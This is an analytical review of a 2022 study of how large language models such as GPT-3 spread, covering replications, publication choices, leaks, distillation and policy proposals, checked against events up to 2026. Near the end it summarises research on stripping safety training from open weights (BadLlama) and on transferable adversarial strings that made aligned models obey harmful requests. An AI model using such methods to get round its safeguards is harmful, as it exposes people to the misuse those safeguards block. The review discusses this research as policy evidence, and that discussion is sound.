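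Commercial sponsors stood to benefit from the models they supported. CoreWeave (2022) announced on 2 February that GPT-NeoX-20B was available that day through GooseAI, a managed service for running models. EleutherAI held back the free download for a week as a thank-you to its donors. Google had given TPU time to people replicating GPT-2. One of them, Brown University student Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane that the company wanted more papers showing what its chips could do. Jack Clark, OpenAI's former head of policy, complained in March 2021 that Google was helping others release ethically difficult models without having to answer for them.

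NVIDIA's motive for giving away software was similar. In 2019 it published Megatron-LM, code that splits the training of one model across many GPUs, which NVIDIA sells. The developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all built on it, and all except Meta seem to have combined it with DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft. Gokaslan said that with Megatron's code and enough money, a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2. Cottier thought the same reasoning applied to the later version of the code and GPT-3. That is hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's experience. Leahy thought the work there needed five to ten good engineers, and Black found both tools frustrating and slow to extend, though he was glad to have them. Their use in four projects, two of them at well-funded companies, suggests that they saved effort, but Cottier could not say how much.

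### Whether GPT-3 came early

Publicity sped others up only if they would have built such models later without it. Cottier therefore estimated when experts would have expected a model of GPT-3's size, based on what they knew just before May 2020. He made three estimates and averaged them.

For the first he extended five historical trends in training compute until they reached 3E+23 FLOP.

| Trend | Months after GPT-3's publication | Weight |
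|---|---|---|
| Language models since the start of deep learning | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models in the recent era of large-scale training | 9 | 0.2 |
| All models in the recent era of large-scale training | 75 | 0.1 |
| All models since the start of deep learning | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large models only | 22 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 24.9 months. However, these trends mostly describe typical systems, and GPT-3 was exceptionally expensive. Cottier allowed for this in his second estimate by calculating when the language trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, since models ten times above the trend line were common. This gave late July 2020, two months after GPT-3. One of his examples was Meena, a chatbot that Google announced in January 2020, which by his figures had used 1.1E+23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's total. The third estimate, 12 months, came from the researcher at the safety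 laboratory, who thought GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier".

Cottier weighted the three at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

0.3 × 24.9 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9

Cottier concluded that GPT-3 arrived 11 months early (90% CI: 5 to 17 months), most likely because OpenAI was willing to spend more than its rivals.

More than two-thirds of that total comes from the first estimate, which Cottier expected to be too late. Its 75-month entry is an outlier, based on noisy data from a short period, and implies that nobody should have expected GPT-3 until the second half of 2026. Without that entry, the first estimate falls to 19.3 months and the final answer to 9.2. Cottier kept the outlier in the average but left it out of the standard deviation of the five results, which was 10 months and would have been 26 with it.

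The range is also too narrow. Cottier took one standard deviation on either side as a 90% CI, but in a normal distribution that covers only about 68% of cases. Using the correct multiple widens the final range from 5–17 months to roughly 1–21. The range should be wider still because the first two estimates use the same data and are therefore correlated, which Cottier acknowledged but did not account for.

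### From eleven months to six

Cottier used the 11 months as a starting point to estimate how much knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models. His best guess was six months, with a 90% CI of 1 to 18 months.

Cottier's two named sources gave different accounts of GPT-3's influence, and neither quantified it. Geoffrey Irving, last author on the Gopher paper, said colleagues at DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Turc, asked whether GPT-3's size and results had surprised leading researchers, replied "I don't think it was surprising" and called it impressive engineering. Both may be right, since a company can expect a result and still assign more people to the work once a rival has achieved it.

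Cottier lowered the estimate because of Turc's answer and because leading laboratories had shown growing interest in such models since 2018, which the compute trends did not fully reflect. He widened the range because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans. He chose the size of both adjustments by intuition. He also counted the safety researcher's "year earlier" twice, first in the 11 months and again as evidence for the speed-up, though he noted that it had little effect on the 11 months.

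Gopher followed GPT-3 by seven months, but that gap doesn't show whether OpenAI's example prompted the project, enlarged it or made no difference. To find out, one would need to know when DeepMind heard about GPT-3 and what it had planned to spend before then. Irving could not say whether the push came from inside knowledge, the GPT-3 paper or the later publicity.

Cottier considered whether another developer had been about to publish a model similar to GPT-3 and held it back after GPT-3 appeared. He thought this less than 50% likely, since six months of extra work would probably have been enough to make such a model look new, and nothing relevant came out in that time. But DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher, so a lack of papers is weak evidence of what laboratories had built.

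Cottier estimated the same six months, with the same range, for how long someone else would have taken to match GPT-3 if OpenAI had not published. Counting from May 2020, a rival model would have been ready in November, a month before DeepMind finished Gopher, and DeepMind had GPT-3 as an example. The figure is more plausible for the scaling laws behind GPT-3, which the Rethink Priorities summary includes in the same estimate, because a team can notice a regularity in small models well before it trains a large one.

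### A dull paper and a popular interface

OpenAI tried to avoid attention when it released GPT-3's paper. A staff member told Shevlane that releasing "just a really big, dull paper" had seemed responsible, given concerns about a race towards human-level AI. The paper did not prominently feature samples of GPT-3's writing, and the company published no accompanying blog post. In June 2020 OpenAI opened its interface to early customers.

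Interest rose sharply only when those customers showed what they had made. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their peak from 28 May until 11 July, then peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July and found that mentions rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working software. Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* (2020) also reported enthusiasm for story generators and search engines, and quoted the head of OpenAI calling the hype "way too much".

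All the important results had been public since May, so publication alone does not explain how widely the news spread. People who would never read a long technical paper could quickly judge a working program. The interface let OpenAI keep control of the weights, but it was also the most persuasive demonstration that a rival was worth building.

This is good evidence about the public but weak evidence about developers. Specialists at Google and DeepMind could have found the paper without Twitter, and Cottier was very uncertain whether the excitement changed any particular company's plans. Publicity may have mattered more elsewhere. Interest as a share of all Google searches was highest in China, followed by South Korea, and developers in both countries announced large models the following year. But few people in China use Google, so its figures for China are unlikely to be representative.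 Cottier ranks publicity first among the accelerants largely on his own judgement.

### What developers published, and why

The developers of all nine models in the case studies described their architecture and training methods, including most of the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as how far each step may change the weights. Developers were much less willing to share code, data and weights.

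| Artifact | Practice among the nine | Cottier's estimate of the effect (90% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | almost always published | saves 8% of the compute for a replica (1% to 20%) |
| Training code | five did not release it | lack of GPT-3's code cost GPT-NeoX-20B two months (one to six) and OPT-175B two weeks (one to six) |
| Training data | only GPT-NeoX-20B's fully released | lack of data and processing code cost GPT-NeoX-20B four weeks (one to ten) |
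| Weights | rarely released, and late | OPT-175B and BLOOM sped up progress on practical tasks by half a month (zero to two months) |

Cottier based the 8% figure partly on one researcher's guess that finding good settings takes perhaps 10% of a project's compute. His own intuition was 35%. He gave the researcher's guess three times the weight of his own, which produced an average of 16%, then halved it because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models. For a project like OPT-175B, the saving comes to about $440,000.

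EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings. In his detailed post, Cottier estimated that this shortened the project by two weeks (90% CI: zero to six weeks), but the Rethink Priorities summary gives one month (zero to three months). He does not explain the difference, and both figures are guesses. EleutherAI said it copied the settings because it could not afford a proper search for a model of that size, so without GPT-3's example the group might have produced a worse model rather than a later one.

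The two-month estimate for missing code is similarly rough. EleutherAI's volunteers worked on their code for more than a year, mostly part-time, and Cottier guessed that a working example would have saved them much of that time. Meta had more engineers and needed only about 11 weeks in all. Cottier was 90% confident that code released a year or more after a model saved the top developers no more than a month, because they already had their own.

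Cottier suspected that laboratories published their methods to make their results credible and to attract researchers, who gain prestige from work that others can check. Commercial interest explains other choices, such as AI21 Labs offering a free tier of its API to attract users.

Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all gave misuse as a reason for withholding models. Turc said that ethical concerns were the most important reason at Google, and that her managers were genuinely worried. Irving said that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could do harm without further safety work. An OpenAI staff member made the more general argument to Shevlane that a developer that spends millions on a model and then uploads the weights gives up its only chance to shape how people use it.

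Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI were reacting against this secrecy. BigScience complained that only a few industrial laboratories had full access to large models. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Pieler, Prashanth and colleagues, 2022) announced the free release of the model's weights and code. In 2019 Leahy decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group, persuaded him that OpenAI's caution was a norm worth supporting. He later favoured opening GPT-3 because he thought researchers with few resources needed to understand such models before more dangerous ones arrived.

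Cottier accepted part of this case. He expected OPT-175B and BLOOM to at least double the amount of relevant research, but doubted that the results would differ much from what people could learn through OpenAI's interface. His doubt is reasonable for studies of a model's behaviour, but it does not apply to research on a model's internals, which was Leahy's main reason for wanting the weights.

### Diffusion cascades and deliberate delays

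Cottier called the combined effect of these releases a diffusion cascade. A closed model spreads faster because other people publish the things needed to build one like it. He identified four drivers and scored their importance so far from 1 to 5:

- Software tools for large-scale training (5), which contain much of the know-how in ready-made form.
- Details that accumulate across many papers (4), even when each developer leaves something out.
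- Smaller open models (3), which show exactly how a design works, although a developer must still train the larger version from scratch.
- Open datasets (3), which save the work of collecting and cleaning text.

NVIDIA based its first Megatron model on GPT-2. OpenAI never released the software it had used to train GPT-3, but in 2021 Narayanan and colleagues explained how to train on thousands of GPUs with the Megatron-LM software, which gave other developers much of what they were missing. Data also passed from one developer to another. EleutherAI's volunteers assembled the Pile, a large public collection of text, for their own models, and Meta then used part of it for OPT-175B.

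These links are well documented, but the scores are Cottier's judgement. If he is right, withholding only a model's weights leaves most of the cascade unaffected, and no laboratory can stop the cascade alone because competitors and chip makers supply many of its parts.

A lab can choose when to reveal its own results. Cottier guessed that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper was published. He allowed three months for testing and writing, which left a delay of four months. Gopher was kept secret for a year, so the same allowance leaves a delay of nine months. Three months may be too short, since Meta took four months to publish OPT-175B after training it. Each extra month of necessary work would shorten both delays by a month.

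OpenAI delayed its paper at least partly on purpose. The staff member told Shevlane that the company held it back because of concerns about advanced AI, but added that a few months "doesn't really count" and that the wait was tense because another group might have published first. Cottier inferred DeepMind's motive for delaying from Irving's explanation of why the company withheld the model itself.

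Cottier thought both delays had probably slowed diffusion significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much. If the guess is right that OpenAI finished GPT-3 in October 2019, DeepMind finished its model 14 months later, which is twice the gap measured from GPT-3's publication.

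## Forecasts and recommendations compared with events since 2022

Cottier expected the leading laboratories to publish less, other groups to release open models in response, and more developers to reach GPT-3's level. He had low to medium confidence in his predictions as a whole. Some cover the five years to December 2027, so they are not yet settled.

| Forecast | Stated confidence | Outcome by December 2026 | Main evidence |
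|---|---|---|---|
| The top three developers publish less, on average, than in 2022 | 70% | right so far | OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training method |
| Google openly publishes fewer of its best language models | 65% | right so far | Gemini's weights are closed; the open Gemma models are smaller |
| At least one developer can match the best models within a year and wants to spread them | 70% | missed for GPT-4, met since | open equals took 16 months for GPT-4 and four for o1 |
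| Open releases in reaction to closed ones last at least five years | none separately | right so far | releases in late 2026 from China, Mistral and Amazon |
| Poorer developers stay frustrated by lack of access | 80% | hard to judge | many open models, but the best remain closed |
| Front-runners stay more than two years ahead of the rest | none | wrong for well-funded followers | DeepSeek's rapid answer to o1 |
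| After five years, far fewer reactive releases | over 50% | too early | Meta has become more cautious |
| About 20 more developers of GPT-3-like models by August 2024 (100 if talent is no barrier) | none | about right, perhaps low | at least 12 newcomers |
| The incentive to steal models grows | none | probably right | alleged mass copying through interfaces |

Cottier derived the fourth forecast from the third and fifth. He reasoned that if poorer developers wanted access and a richer one could keep up, the richer one would eventually provide it. If his 80% and 70% probabilities for these conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is only 56%.

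### What the leading laboratories stopped publishing

In all nine of Cottier's cases, the developers described how the model was built and trained. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Cottier had listed similar motives for withholding details, namely keeping a technical lead, protecting commercial property and preventing misuse. He had also suggested that developers might withhold details to avoid regulation.

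Google became more secretive too. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, had told staff to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Cottier's separate forecast about Google's trained models has also held, though it was fairly easy to make because Google had already withheld LaMDA and PaLM.

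By contrast, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing the weights. Anthropic, which has since joined the top three, doesn't release its models' weights either. The forecast was about the average, so one release of weaker models does not disprove it.

Secrecy among the leading developers limited diffusion less than it might have, because the companies behind them published the kind of information they withheld. Meta described the training of its Llama 3 models at length in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same for its own models. These publications continued the diffusion cascade, though the leading developers contributed less to it.

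### Whether GPT-3's two years was typical

When a reader asked how much his conclusions depended on having chosen GPT-3, Cottier guessed that his probabilities would shift by 20 percentage points on average if his cases did not generalise. Two later models, GPT-4 and o1, give some idea of how far the cases generalise. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and had trained it to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

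| Time from publication to… | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| another developer announcing a similar model | 12 months (HyperCLOVA, uncertain) | 9 months (Gemini Ultra, disputed) or 12 (Claude 3 Opus) | 2 months (DeepSeek's preview of R1, in mathematics) |
| similar weights that anyone can download | about 26 months (BLOOM, weaker) | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) | 4 months (DeepSeek-R1) |
| a declared replication | 23 months (OPT-175B, disputed) | cannot be measured | cannot be measured |

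The last row is empty for the later models because Cottier required a replica to have an identical architecture, and OpenAI did not disclose the architectures of those models. There is also no later equivalent of his seven-month figure for Gopher, because rivals now seldom disclose when they finished training.

By these measures, GPT-3's two years was unusually long. Part of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 arises because the waits are counted from publication, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 for seven months between finishing its training in August 2022 and publishing it. Counted from the end of training, the wait for a comparable model with downloadable weights was 23 months for GPT-4 and, if Cottier's guess of October 2019 is right, 33 months for GPT-3.

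The o1 case is different because OpenAI's advance was a further stage of training applied to an existing model, and DeepSeek already had a strong model to apply it to. DeepSeek put the cost of that stage at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of the underlying model, V3. Before o1, DeepSeek lacked evidence that the method worked, much as DeepMind and Google lacked evidence about scale before GPT-3. A follower that has the chips and staff can move quickly once a leader shows that something is possible, so the four-month delay is not a good guide to the normal delay for a model that needs far more compute than any before it.

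Individual cases can mislead, but Epoch AI has also compared many open and closed models to measure the lag between them. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), its first estimate, which Cottier co-wrote, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark, and by about 15 months in training compute (90% CI: 6 to 22). In October 2025 Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated that open models lagged by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated a lag of seven months for Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so benchmark lags may understate the gap in ordinary use, as they probably did for OPT-175B.

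These figures support Cottier's forecast that a willing developer would stay within a year of the frontier, except for the 16 months after GPT-4. They count against his expectation of a lead of more than two years, unless "the rest" means universities and volunteers.

Companies have continued to release open models into late 2026. The French company Mistral released one, described in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, October 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). A Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

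Amazon's pitch suggests a motive that Cottier did not consider. He explained open releases as a reaction to secretive laboratories, but Amazon is also reacting to other open models. Meta, his main example of a company that might keep up and keep releasing its models, has become less certain to release them. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Cottier thought open releases might dwindle after 2027 either because companies like Meta became less willing to release their models or because the leaders got too far ahead for anyone to match them.

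### How many developers followed

Cottier based his forecast of 20 more developers on the threefold saving in compute that he had derived from DeepMind's scaling laws. He assumed that a threefold fall in cost would let ten times as many organisations afford GPT-3-like models, which would raise the number of developers from about 10 to 100. He then cut this to 20 by intuition, because he thought few of them would have the staff.

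Published sizes and token counts allow a partial check. By the usual approximation, training BloombergGPT, from the financial-data company Bloomberg, took about 1.7E+23 FLOP (50 billion parameters and 569 billion tokens). Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 2.4E+23, and DeepSeek's first large model took 8E+23. Alibaba, 01.AI, Baichuan, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, MosaicML, Stability AI and the LLM360 project also published dense models above the 1E+23 FLOP threshold before August 2024. Cohere and Mistral released dense models with more than 100 billion parameters but did not publish token counts. Those models would have passed the threshold with fewer than 170 billion tokens, about half of what GPT-3 used.

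That makes 12 newcomers, but the list is incomplete, so the total was probably close to or above 20, and well below 100. The forecast was fairly accurate, although it assumed too large a saving. Cheaper chips and the investment that followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 are more likely to explain the number of newcomers.

The count also depends increasingly on Cottier's restriction to dense models, which excluded a few models from the survey in 2022 but would now exclude much of the frontier. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Its 14.8 trillion training tokens imply about 3.3E+24 FLOP, 33 times Cottier's threshold, but V3 is not GPT-3-like by his definition because it is not dense. The definition also excludes DeepSeek-R1, which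 DeepSeek built on V3, and gpt-oss-120b.

### Leaks and copying through outputs

Cottier found no leaks among his cases, but a large one occurred three months after he published. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models offered to approved researchers, as OPT-175B had been. Within about a week someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. Training the largest version took about 5.5E+23 FLOP, and Meta reported that even the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

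Limiting access to approved researchers fails as soon as one of them shares the file. Meta released Llama 2 for general download in July 2023 rather than returning to tighter control. A smaller leak followed in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had posted a watermarked copy of one of the company's models. Cottier had suggested research on hidden identifying marks as a defence against leaks. Such marks can help investigators trace who leaked a model, but the leaked copies remain in circulation.

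A model can be copied without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Cottier mentioned such attacks in his definitions as a route to replication, but none of his nine cases involved one. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University carried out a basic version, spending less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and less than $100 on retraining the smallest LLaMA with them. The result, Alpaca, imitated the OpenAI model's way of following instructions, though not its full range of abilities.

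OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation, which it suspected was linked to DeepSeek. *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese firms had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models*, Google has also warned of attackers who use legitimate access to extract training material, though it accepts that distillation has proper uses.

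The accusers compete with the firms they accuse, and the number of accounts does not show how much the copying improved anyone's model. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens, about a twentieth of GPT-3's training text. That is too little to replace ordinary training but could help teach a model particular skills. If the allegations are right, the API that let OpenAI keep GPT-3's weights private has itself become a means of diffusion.

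### Limiting compute

Cottier wanted to delay transformative AI by reducing diffusion, have fewer leading developers, favour the more responsible ones, and support outside scrutiny and safety research as a check on the leaders. The Rethink Priorities summary describes his specific proposals as "probably worth doing", subject to further study.

Cottier thought efforts to limit diffusion should focus on compute, because he expected scale to remain crucial and because chips are easier to control than data or ideas. He proposed no measures of his own, since others had already written about such measures.

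The main difficulty is that reproducing any given ability takes less and less compute. According to a RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace had continued, matching GPT-3 at the end of 2026 would take roughly 900 times less compute than OpenAI used. Even a much slower trend would make a fixed compute threshold ineffective. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of this progress in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More organisations can reach a given level, but the largest investors can use the improvements to go further, and so may keep their lead. Limits on compute are therefore better suited to delaying the spread of new abilities than to containing old ones.

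They also restrict the people who might check on the leaders. *Beyond Release (2025)* points out that many researchers may be unable to use an open model if it needs a lot of compute. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would take about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, three times the storage that BLOOM required. Cottier's support for outside research would need to include access to chips, or his first recommendation would undermine it.

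### Withholding data and ideas

Cottier advised developers not to release large new datasets. If there was enough demand, the owner could offer structured access, letting others train models on the data without receiving a copy. He believed this idea was new and wanted to have it ready in case data became scarcer. He also raised the possibility that data-labelling companies could vet their customers.

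Developers have not followed Cottier's main advice. In 2024 Hugging Face published FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Most of the pressure to restrict data has come from its owners. *VIADUCT* (2026) reports more than 50 lawsuits against AI developers and growing technical barriers to web crawlers. Copyright and privacy may therefore restrict the supply of data more than concern about advanced AI has.

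Closed datasets are harder to inspect. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public index of images used to train image generators. Investigators could examine the index because it was open, although openness had also helped the material spread. Under structured access, outsiders could inspect a dataset only if its owner allowed audits as well as training, and Cottier's proposal does not settle whether owners would have to do so.

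Cottier recommended private discussions among the top developers about algorithmic insights. He guessed that if respected researchers prepared their arguments well, there was a 20% chance (90% CI: 1% to 50%) that the developers would publish one fewer insight a year as important as DeepMind's scaling laws. That averages to one insight withheld every five years. Those laws were later corrected, so the insight he used for comparison was also less important than he thought.

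Competition has since made the leading laboratories more secretive anyway, but ideas also come from other developers. When DeepSeek released R1, it explained how to train a reasoning model, which OpenAI had declined to do for o1. An agreement among three American companies would not have prevented DeepSeek from publishing its method. Withholding methods also prevents outsiders from checking results or building safety work on them.

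Such discussions now carry a legal risk too. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce (November 2026), in *AI & Antitrust*, reported that most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question on the issue opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

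The allegation in the suit concerns slowing development, and each company can still decide for itself what to publish. But a private understanding to withhold research would be more vulnerable to such a claim than public statements are. Cottier's plan would be safer if a regulator supervised the talks, though they would then not be private in the way he intended.

His last recommendation, that top developers invest more in protecting their information, still holds up well, though he had not studied the costs. In a separate report on securing model weights, RAND researchers argue that adequate protection could require large investments beginning well before the most dangerous models exist. However, better security would not stop paying customers from distilling a model, and strict secrecy can make it harder for staff to raise concerns outside the company.

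### The case for and against open weights

In *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, Cottier proposed spreading artifacts that do good, such as a tool that makes it easier to deploy models responsibly, while limiting those that do harm. He noted that diffusion can help with scrutiny, safety research and defence against misuse, and that an available model can weaken the incentive to build a rival. He left open which artifacts belong in each group.

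For trained models at or beyond the state of the art, Cottier generally favoured structured access, provided that they had valuable uses in research or commerce. His intuition was that AI would help attackers more than defenders, because detecting and neutralising harm seemed harder than causing it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that studies of misuse should measure marginal risk, the harm that an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Most of the studies they reviewed had not measured it. They also credit open models with spreading power more widely and making research easier to reproduce.

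On the other side, in *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters for less than $200. Any safeguard that a developer builds into open weights may be just as easy to remove, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if a danger appears later. How much this matters depends on how harmful the model is without its safeguards.

Some research helps both attackers and defenders. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. Developers could then try to fix the weakness, but anyone else with the open models' weights could have found it too. The researchers needed those weights, which weakens Cottier's view that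 OpenAI's interface was nearly as good as having the weights for most research.

Which side of the dispute is right depends largely on what a particular model can do. Marginal risk is a sound test for a model that resembles those already available. It is less reassuring for a series of releases, because each one raises the baseline for judging the next. Restricting the most capable models avoids that problem but lets a few companies decide who may study and use them. Cottier's aim of helping "more favorable" developers to lead also requires someone to decide which developers those are.

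Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) that decision-makers do not yet understand the effects of different kinds of access well enough to choose responsibly among them. Governments are nevertheless making these choices. In October 2026, four years after Cottier's sequence, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

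Cottier and China's commerce ministry both consider access through an interface less risky than handing over the model, and both give preventing misuse as an aim. But Cottier also wanted developers to withhold large new datasets and key insights, whereas the ministry's draft largely exempts open publication.
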